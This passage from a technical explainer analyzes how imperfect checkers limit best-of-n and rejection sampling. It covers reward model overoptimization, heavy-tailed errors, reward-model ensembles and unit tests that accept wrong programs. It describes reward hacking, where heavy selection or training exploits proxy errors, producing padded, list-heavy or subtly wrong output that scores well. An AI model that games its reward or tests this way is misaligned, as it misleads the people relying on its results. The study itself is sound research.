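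The ceiling may also apply to training. *ROC-n-reroll* considers a model trained to produce answers that score above a threshold, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling, and so the same share of wrong ones. The result assumes that the checker always gives the same answer the same verdict. Random flips did little damage to training in Hou's experiment, but they are a milder kind of error because they do not consistently reward any particular wrong answer.

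### Small runs do not predict large ones

The two checkers with an area of 0.76 are equally accurate with one sample and with two, but their ceilings are 53 points apart. *ROC-n-reroll* proves a more general result about any checker with a ceiling below 100% whose accuracy has been measured up to some n. Two other checkers can match all of those measurements as closely as one likes, even though the accuracy of one goes to zero as n grows and that of the other goes to 100%.

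The proof changes the ROC curve only at FPRs below some value δ, which shifts best-of-n accuracy by at most n(1 − p)δ. With p = 0.3, ten samples and δ = 0.01%, the shift is at most 0.07 percentage points, too small for an experiment to detect. But the limit of accuracy as n grows depends entirely on that part of the curve. If the changed checker ranks the top 0.01% of wrong answers above all right ones, best-of-n will eventually draw one of those wrong answers and pick it.

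If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, so a result at small n is a lower bound for larger n, but it still sets no useful upper bound. For concave curves made of straight pieces, the failure rate on a question is a constant, which more sampling cannot reduce, plus terms that shrink exponentially with n. A term that shrinks by 0.01% with each sample falls by only about 1% over the first hundred samples, so it is hard to distinguish from the constant even though it eventually goes to zero.

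The winner among n answers usually comes from about the top 1/n of all scores, so forecasting best-of-1,000 depends on the ROC curve at an FPR of around 0.1%. Measuring that part of the curve directly requires labelling many thousands of wrong answers to the same question.

Iyengar ran into this problem on SWE-bench Verified when he used trials of two to six attempts to forecast the results of top-score selection with up to 16 attempts. His forecast was 5 points too high when he estimated the upper end of the score distribution from the data, and 7 points too low when he assumed a bell-curve shape there. Fitting a power law to the trial results did better, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for his best formula-based version. So short extrapolations can work in practice. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, and it matters most when the large run is hundreds of times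 the size of the trial.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

*ROC-n-reroll* tested the formulas with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, using them to write and check answers. The checkers reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10. Most of the tests used the average of five such scores.

The first test covered a few GSM8K questions, chosen because the small model Qwen3-1.7B had got them wrong. For each question, the team drew and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve from them, and compared the formulas' predictions with simulated runs. The predictions were close, with an error below one percentage point on one question answered by Llama-3.2-3B. This mainly checks the mathematics, because the simulated runs drew on the same 1,000 answers as the ROC curves. It does not show that a curve estimated from one set of answers can predict accuracy on another.

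One question was a good example of the extrapolation problem, because best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for different checkers up to three samples and then diverged. On another question, rejection sampling clearly beat best-of-n for both checkers, although one checker's ROC curve was not quite concave.

The second test used all the GSM8K test questions and MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B checked them. Rejection sampling drew at most 25 answers per question and was marked wrong if it accepted none. The theorems are for single questions, but the averages showed the same pattern, with rejection sampling ahead at small budgets and best-of-n catching up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the small and large checkers did equally well at small budgets but differed noticeably at larger ones, so the difference would not have shown up in a trial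 with two or three samples per question.

Rejection sampling often stopped after only a few draws, even when the team set the threshold at the maximum score, because the checkers gave many answers full marks. No threshold could separate these tied answers.

### Tied scores

When answers tie for the highest score, a system has to break the tie somehow, and the ceiling becomes the precision of that score, meaning the share of answers with that score that are correct. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula. Its questions are about cause and effect, and they typically describe which variables influence which and ask for a set of variables to adjust for when estimating a particular effect. Several sets may be valid, so the votes for right answers split and a wrong answer can win a majority vote. The paper's checker, CALVER, gives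 each answer one point for each of six checks it passes, and the system keeps the earliest answer with the highest score.

For each score s, let w_s be the share of answers with that score that are right, and let Q_s be the share of all answers that score s or less. The highest score among n answers is exactly s with probability Q_s^n − Q_(s−1)^n, so

accuracy = the sum over all scores s of w_s × (Q_s^n − Q_(s−1)^n)

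Iyengar proves the same formula for ties broken at random. As n grows, the system almost always finds an answer with the highest possible score, and accuracy approaches the precision of that score.

A made-up example shows how the formula works. Two judges score answers 0, 1 or 2. Both give 40% of answers a 0, 50% a 1 and 10% a 2, and the generator has p = 0.3. For the first judge, 5% of the answers scored 0 are right, as are 40% of those scored 1 and 80% of those scored 2. For the second, the shares are 5%, 50% and 30%, so the top score is less reliable than the middle one.

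| Samples | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 42% |
| 10 | 66% | 37% |
| 50 | 80% | 30% |

Vaidya and colleagues also calculate how one more sample changes accuracy. Each pair of neighbouring scores contributes a term, which is positive if the higher score is more precise than the lower one and negative if it is less precise. As n grows, the terms for low scores become negligible first, so eventually only the top two scores determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

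### Why overall discrimination is not enough

The area under the curve counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, including pairs in which both answers score too low to win. At large n, only the order of the top-scored answers matters. For example, Vaidya and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate CALVER's score from 0 to 6, with a typical error of 0.83 points. On 4,500 sets of eight answers, the original checker picked a right answer 79.9% of the time, the imitation 77.1% and majority voting 77.0%. The imitation's accuracy did not improve with larger sets, while the original's kept improving. They attribute this to the imitation's errors, which are small relative to the scale but large enough to swap top answers with neighbouring scores.

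A judge can also fail by giving its top score too freely. On 498 of the causal questions, a 12-billion-parameter judge gave the maximum score to 78% of the answers. Even if those included every right answer, a top-scored answer would be at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3, times as likely to be right as a randomly chosen one. The first sample was right 7.2% of the time, so if all questions were equally hard, no number of samples would lift this judge above about 9%. With eight samples, its choices were right 6.0% of the time, although 23.1% of the sets of eight contained a right answer. A 72-billion-parameter judge spread its scores much more widely but reached only 8.6%, about the same as voting.

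Published areas can also overstate how well a checker chooses between answers to the same question, because they often pool answers to different questions. Iyengar found an area of 0.79 for the SWE-bench checker when he pooled all the patches, and 0.75 when he compared only patches for the same bug. The checker is more lenient on easy bugs, whose patches are right more often. This raises the pooled area but does not help to choose between two patches for the same bug.

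Success on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee success on another. Iyengar's data includes a score from a project called Weaver, which combines many weak checkers into one. On 500 MATH problems, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% of the time with four samples and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for filtering with AI judges. On the science questions of GPQA, picking by Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for filtering with a single call to a randomly chosen judge.

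## Overoptimizing a reward model

Answers to a math problem are right or wrong, but a summary or a piece of advice can be better or worse by degrees. The usual checker for such tasks is a reward model trained on human comparisons. A person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to score that answer higher. The model's score is called the proxy reward, and the true quality it stands for is called the gold reward. Best-of-n selection helps only to the extent that the answer with the highest proxy reward also has a high gold reward.

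### The gain with bell-curve scores

In the simplest case, proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation r. Each follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Measure both in standard deviations from the generator's average. An answer with score s then has an average quality of r × s, so

expected gain in quality = r × expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve

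A University of Washington table puts the highest of ten draws at 1.54 on average. For larger n, the formula in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the average gap between the highest and lowest draw, and half of that gap is the expected highest draw. For r = 0.5 the gains are:

| Samples | Highest score, on average | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
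| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

An answer 1.25 standard deviations above average is better than about 89% of the generator's answers, and one at 1.93 is better than about 97%. The gain keeps growing with n, but only about as fast as the square root of log n. A hundredfold increase in samples, from 100 to 10,000, adds 0.68 standard deviations.

The winner's score overstates its quality. For instance, if the score is the true quality plus independent noise with three times the variance, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5. The top scorer among 100 answers then appears to be 5.0 standard deviations of quality above average, but three quarters of that is noise.

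### Gold and proxy reward models

With bell curves, more selection gives smaller and smaller gains but never does harm. With real reward models, it can do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on the subject borrows their design.

Collecting human judgments at the scale needed is too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human, and its score was defined as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then answered a broad range of written instructions. For each proxy, the team picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and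 looked up its gold reward.

They measured the amount of selection by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. An answer that outscores a share u of all answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be the output as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

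K = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 3.6 nats (natural-log units) for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. It does not depend on the reward model, provided there are no ties.

The proxy reward of the winners kept rising with n. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, which is overoptimization. With d as the square root of K, and the generator's average gold reward set to zero, the curve fitted

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

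Here α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which further selection erodes it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If a best-of-n curve peaked at n = 1,000, it would return to zero at about n = 50 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they ran an experiment up to n = 60,000.

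Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew, and larger proxies gave better gold rewards overall. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold reward, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

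Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to earn a high proxy reward, also overoptimized. It needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so K measures selection pressure well within one method but poorly across methods.

The paper shows which answers a proxy with 12 million parameters picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With one sample, the answer was a ramble about mussels. With ten, it was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward than the sponge (0.90, up from 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34). With 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, although the sponge is the riddle's answer. Gao and colleagues list this kind of gap as a limitation, because their design measures the gap between the proxy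 and gold models but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues note that normally distributed noise cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and heavy selection will then pick answers that are far too long.

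Even rare scoring errors can cause overoptimization. In a made-up example, a checker scores 999 answers in 1,000 at exactly their true quality and gives the remaining one a random score between 10 and 20, far above any correct score. The correlation between score and quality is 0.90. The table compares the gains in true quality from this checker, from one whose scores are jointly normal with true quality at the same correlation, and from a third whose mis-scored answers are one standard deviation worse than average (correlation 0.89).

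| Samples | Jointly normal, r = 0.90 | Mis-scored answers average | Mis-scored answers poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

With up to 100 samples, the three are hard to tell apart. With 10,000, the pool almost certainly contains an answer that the reward model scored too highly, and best-of-n selects it.

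Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this type in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens to quality when the proxy reward becomes extreme. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. Bell curves are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

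The tail of the error distribution matters because a high score, the sum of quality and error, can come from a good answer with a moderate error or an average answer with a huge one. Suppose an answer scores 10, and quality and error follow independent standard normal distributions. An error of 10 has a probability on the order of e^−50, while a quality of 5 combined with an error of 5 has one on the order of e^−25. Almost all answers that score 10 are therefore good answers whose errors also raised their scores. If the error instead follows a power law, an error of 10 is only unusual, and average answers with huge errors are far more common than good answers with moderate ones. A high score is then almost no evidence of quality.

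Two of their theorems apply to a system that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, and both assume that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the generator's ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without bound.

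The other theorems concern training, where developers usually penalize KL divergence to stop the model from drifting towards answers that exploit the reward model. This penalty isn't guaranteed to work when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward by ten by getting a reward of ten million on one answer in a million. It would still barely differ from the original model, and its other answers might not have improved at all.

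Errors with exactly exponential tails lie on the boundary between those that let quality keep rising with n and those that eventually make it fall. If quality follows a bell curve and an independent error follows a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back), with the variances chosen to give r = 0.5, the gain levels off at 0.82 standard deviations. With a bell-curve error, it would reach 1.93 at 10,000 samples and keep rising. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds the same three patterns in best-of-n simulations with quality spread evenly over a fixed range. Up to n = 512, quality kept rising with bell-curve errors and never fell convincingly with Laplace errors. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distribution, it turned down at every correlation tested.

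One of those t-distributions had only slightly heavy tails (30 degrees of freedom), and its curve was still rising at 512 samples. The theory predicts that this curve will turn down too, but only far beyond the range tested. A higher correlation delayed and softened the downturns without removing them. As with right-or-wrong answers, a rising curve in a small run is therefore weak evidence about how the curve will behave in a large one.

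### Tails and independence in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

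Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama, further than best-of-n with a million samples. That model's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They conclude that the rewards look light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

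The theorems of Kwa and colleagues imply that overoptimization should not happen if errors are light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. The features that raise a proxy reward by mistake may be ones that people dislike, such as padding. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. I also expect error and quality to be dependent, because a reward model learns which features go with good answers, and its errors come from relying on those features where they no longer indicate quality.

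Kwa and colleagues use a small example to show that light-tailed errors don't guarantee continued gains when the errors depend on quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of average get a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all other answers are scored exactly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the middling answers, because only they have errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of selected quality at zero, but it is in fact one standard deviation above average, since the best of the middling answers need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, the gain in quality eventually stops.

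Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze two cases without assuming that quality and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, with any correlation, and quality varies more than error, then quality grows without limit as the proxy does. If instead the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values go with the worst answers, selection drives quality to its minimum. This is worse than the return to average in the independent case and resembles the last column of the table above. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

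### How much selection the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M preference comparisons and a divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows as

√(min(log M, K))

The K part repeats the bell-curve result. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, no selection method with divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K). With a perfect checker, best-of-n comes close to this bound. At n = 100, it gains 2.51 standard deviations, and the bound is 2.69.

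The log M part comes from the limited information in M comparisons. The paper assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a comparison carries information only about the two answers in it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, so the checker has information about at most about 2pM relevant answers. For every other answer, its best estimate is the average. At best, the checker can find the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of 2pM draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

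If p is one in a thousand, for example, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 3 million allow at most 4.2. This limit depends on the information in the checker. Drawing more answers cannot raise it, because the checker cannot tell the additional answers apart.

To show that a checker can get near the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large M and K, the gain is at least about 71% of the upper bound. The same law holds, with a smaller constant, if the labels are noisy and close pairs are mislabelled most often. The law also suggests setting K to log(pM), which means drawing about 2.7 samples for each relevant comparison.

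The team tested the law on real reward models because these generalize from one answer to another, which p represents only roughly. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, so M could range from 600 to 300,000. On 128 new prompts, the team drew 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

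For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) fit these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve based on √M and 0.571 for one based on M. Across proxy sizes, the R² of the √(log M) curve was between 0.97 and 0.99 with clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 when noise had changed a third of the labels.

These results are good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fitted almost as well with clean labels (0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones, though the square root fitted better for both larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit used ten trained models and had two free parameters. More comparisons always came with more prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra labels from the effect of more varied prompts. The team used the gold reward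 to find the best n, which a developer without a gold reward could not do.

### Flat ceilings and falling curves

An accept-or-reject checker has a flat ceiling, while Gao and colleagues' curves fall. Both follow from one formula. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers that outscore a share u of all answers. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of such answers by n × u^(n−1), so

expected quality = ∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

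As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, and expected quality approaches q(1), the average quality of the highest-scored answers. When answers are either right or wrong, quality is 1 or 0, and q(1) is the precision at the top score.

If a checker only accepts or rejects, q has two levels, and expected quality levels off at the higher one as n grows. With a reward model, q can keep changing up to the highest scores. If q keeps rising, as it does with normally distributed errors, expected quality keeps increasing with n. If q rises over most of the range but drops near the top, expected quality can rise and then fall as n grows.

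In Aouad and colleagues' theory, gold reward levels off rather than falling, for a related reason. The ideal checker scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an unfamiliar answer gets an average score. With this checker, the expected gold reward of any selection equals its expected proxy reward, so raising the expected proxy reward cannot lower the expected gold reward. Overoptimization requires a checker that gives high scores to answers it has no good evidence about.

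Accuracy can also fall as n grows on questions with one right answer, not only where quality is graded. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among answers to such questions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines six recent reward models, which score right answers higher on average. However, the spread of their scores suggests that wrong answers may dominate among the very highest scores. Accuracy with these models often rose slowly, levelled off or fell, while coverage rose quickly.

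Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the same analysis allows four patterns, depending on the conditions: steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overestimates every answer by the same large amount does no damage, because it ranks answers exactly as the true reward does.

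### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one should get a low score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five proxies trained on the same data from different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and n went up to 12,500. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

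With proxies of 44 million parameters, the final results of ensembles were up to about 30% better than those of a single proxy with clean labels and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. The lowest-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimization. Averaging overoptimized with noisy labels, because one member that scores an answer far too high can pull up the average. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

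Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They trained 25 models per task, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, the answers picked by an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs beat the generator's unselected answers on 90% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single model.

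Some errors survived in every ensemble because every member made them. When the team trained generators against the ensembles, about half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. These results came from reinforcement learning, which moved the generators much further than best-of-n with at most 64 samples. The team's explanation is that reward models disagree usefully about borderline answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Coste and colleagues' design could not fully test for this because its labels came from the gold model, with at most random mistakes, so the proxies had no systematic human bias to learn in common.

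In the bell-curve example, averaging reward models helps much less when they share errors. With r = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of quality. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, which raises r to 0.79 and the gain at 10,000 samples from 1.93 to 3.04. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the same five models raise r only to 0.53 and the gain to 2.05, and an unlimited number of models would raise the gain to just 2.09. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that search can still exploit errors the members share, and the same limit applies to panels of AI judges.

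Another remedy is to measure how unusual an answer is and penalize it accordingly. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the reward. On GSM8K this raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%. Using the reward model's scores therefore lowered accuracy on those tasks, and the penalty undid only part of the harm.

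## What unit tests let through

One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early open model, wrote a function that also cuts off everything after the decimal point. The exercise's tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed. It failed a later, larger set of tests that included decimals.

When an exercise has two sets of tests, researchers can count false acceptances by using the smaller set as the checker and treating the larger one as the truth. Stroebl and colleagues did this to find out whether a weak model with unlimited attempts can match one attempt from a strong model. Their study was posted in 2024 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

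### Weak models against one attempt from GPT-4o

The team used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, with the original tests as the checker. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which other researchers had built by adding many more tests to the same exercises. If some programs that passed are still wrong, the true ceilings are lower than those in the study.

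The models ranged from CodeGen-6B and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, and included Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models. All date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind today's best. The team used at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They drew 1,000 from Command Light because it rarely passed the tests.

With unlimited sampling, a model's success rate on an exercise is capped at the share of its accepted programs that are correct, which a few hundred samples are enough to estimate. The team compared each model's ceiling with the success rate of a single GPT-4o answer. Some of the weaker models had lower ceilings, so they could not catch up however many samples they drew. Models with lower success rates on one attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. This relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks and held across model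 families.

Poor tests on some exercises caused most of this. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, and the relationship was steeper on those exercises alone.

The 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP exercises are those left after exclusions. The team dropped 14 HumanEval and 29 MBPP exercises where some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, and reports that this made no significant difference. On the remaining exercises the checker never rejects a correct program, so the study measures only false acceptances. The team also dropped 28 MBPP exercises where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended benchmark compared large numbers.

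Weak models produced no passing program for some exercises, so precision on those exercises is unknown. The team calculated bounds by setting it to 0% and then to 100%. The upper bound has little practical value, since a model that never passes the tests in hundreds of attempts will not solve the exercise in any ordinary number of attempts.

A close reading of ten accepted but wrong programs turned up logical errors, unhandled special cases and slow code. One program by Code Llama 7B sorts number words such as "three one five" correctly but drops repeated words. Some special cases were ambiguous. For example, one program stops with an error when it gets an empty list, while the extended tests expect an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguities to affect weak and strong models about equally, but did not test this.

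The wrong programs were also harder to read. The team asked the models to follow simple style rules, such as using a naming convention or commenting every line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule.

### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar reanalyzed the same HumanEval programs and found that the FPR rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, whose abstract reports a strong correlation between a model's success rate and its "false positive rate" without giving the direction. Their correlation is negative and his is positive because their rate is one minus precision, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

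Suppose each model writes 1,000 programs, and that Vicuna-7B gets 10% of them right and GPT-4o 87%. These two success rates are assumptions for illustration, while the FPRs are Iyengar's:

| | Vicuna-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 130 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 14 | 40 |
| FPR | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

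A wrong program from GPT-4o is about twenty times as likely to pass the unit tests, but GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. The table puts Vicuna's ceiling at 88%, which is too high because the table treats all exercises as equally hard. Variation in difficulty lowers the ceiling, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B.

In Iyengar's figures, each wrong program from a weak model is less likely to pass the tests than one from a strong model, but there are many more wrong programs for each correct one. The weak model's mistakes are probably easier to catch because they often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's tend to be near misses that fail only on unusual ones. The larger number of wrong programs suggests a simpler explanation than the one from Stroebl and colleagues, who suggest that weak models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the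 exercises less well.

Iyengar reused the HumanEval and MBPP samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so his results on those benchmarks are not independent evidence. His CodeContests data are new. He ran 80,403 programs from three models against the public tests and then the full set, and again the stronger models had higher false positive rates.

He found the same effect with reward models, but there he could remove it by adjusting the acceptance threshold, which unit tests don't have. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version, because the larger model's answers score higher overall. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is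 what chance would give.

An FPR measured on one generator can therefore be badly wrong for another. With Vicuna's FPR of 1.5%, the table would predict that 0.2% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, but the actual figure is about 4%.

Recent papers still use "false positive rate" in two senses. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses it for the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests, while *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses it for the share of passing programs that are incorrect, which is one minus precision.

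### When a wrong answer costs something

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it can be worse, for instance if a bug reaches customers. Suppose a correct answer is worth B and a wrong one costs C, and let q be the precision. Accepting an answer is worth q × B − (1 − q) × C on average, which is positive only if

q > C/(B + C)

If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a correct one, precision must exceed 50% for a net benefit. If the harm is four times the benefit, precision must exceed 80%, and if it is eight times, precision must exceed about 89%.

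If all tasks were equally hard, this rule would never limit n. Precision would be the same on every attempt, so a system should either keep sampling until the checker accepts an answer or not start. A finite best n appears when tasks differ in difficulty and the system can't tell which are hard, because an accepted answer is then less likely to be correct the more rejections came before it.

Take 100 tasks, 50 easy ones with p = 0.5 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.01. The checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On easy tasks its precision is 95%, and on hard tasks it is 17%. The system stops at the first accepted answer and gives up after n attempts, and a correct answer is worth 1:

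| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Net value if C = 1 | Net value if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 31.2 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 35.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 35.4 | −4.6 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 21.8 | −73.6 |
| Unlimited | 56.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 | −119.9 |

The number of correct answers rises with each row of the table, so a benchmark that counts only successes would favour unlimited sampling. With C = 1, net value peaks at four attempts and is no higher at twenty attempts than at one.

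The cost rule gives the same stopping points. An answer the checker accepts is correct 87% of the time on the first attempt, 81% on the second, 71% on the third, 59% on the fourth and 45% on the fifth. With C = 1 the required precision is 50%, so the fifth attempt is the first that loses value. With C = 4 the required precision is 80%, so the system should stop after two attempts. With C = 8 the required precision is 89%, which the first attempt doesn't reach, so the best n is zero.

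Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval. They took up to 200 programs per exercise from each model in random order and stopped at the first one that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the penalty being tested, and returning no program scored 0. They repeated this 1,000 times with reshuffled samples. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best n was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The score did not count computation, so the limit comes entirely from the wrong programs.

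The study's two-group model of Llama 3.1 8B follows the same rule. Its precision on the first four attempts is 84%, 58%, 42% and 38%. Penalties of 0.7, 1 and 2 for a false positive require precisions of 41%, 50% and 67%, so the best n is 3, 2 and 1 respectively. At a penalty of 10 the best n is zero, as it was for almost every model tested.

For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew much more slowly with extra attempts than it did for Llama 3.1 70B. Their best n was therefore much higher, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference between the models.

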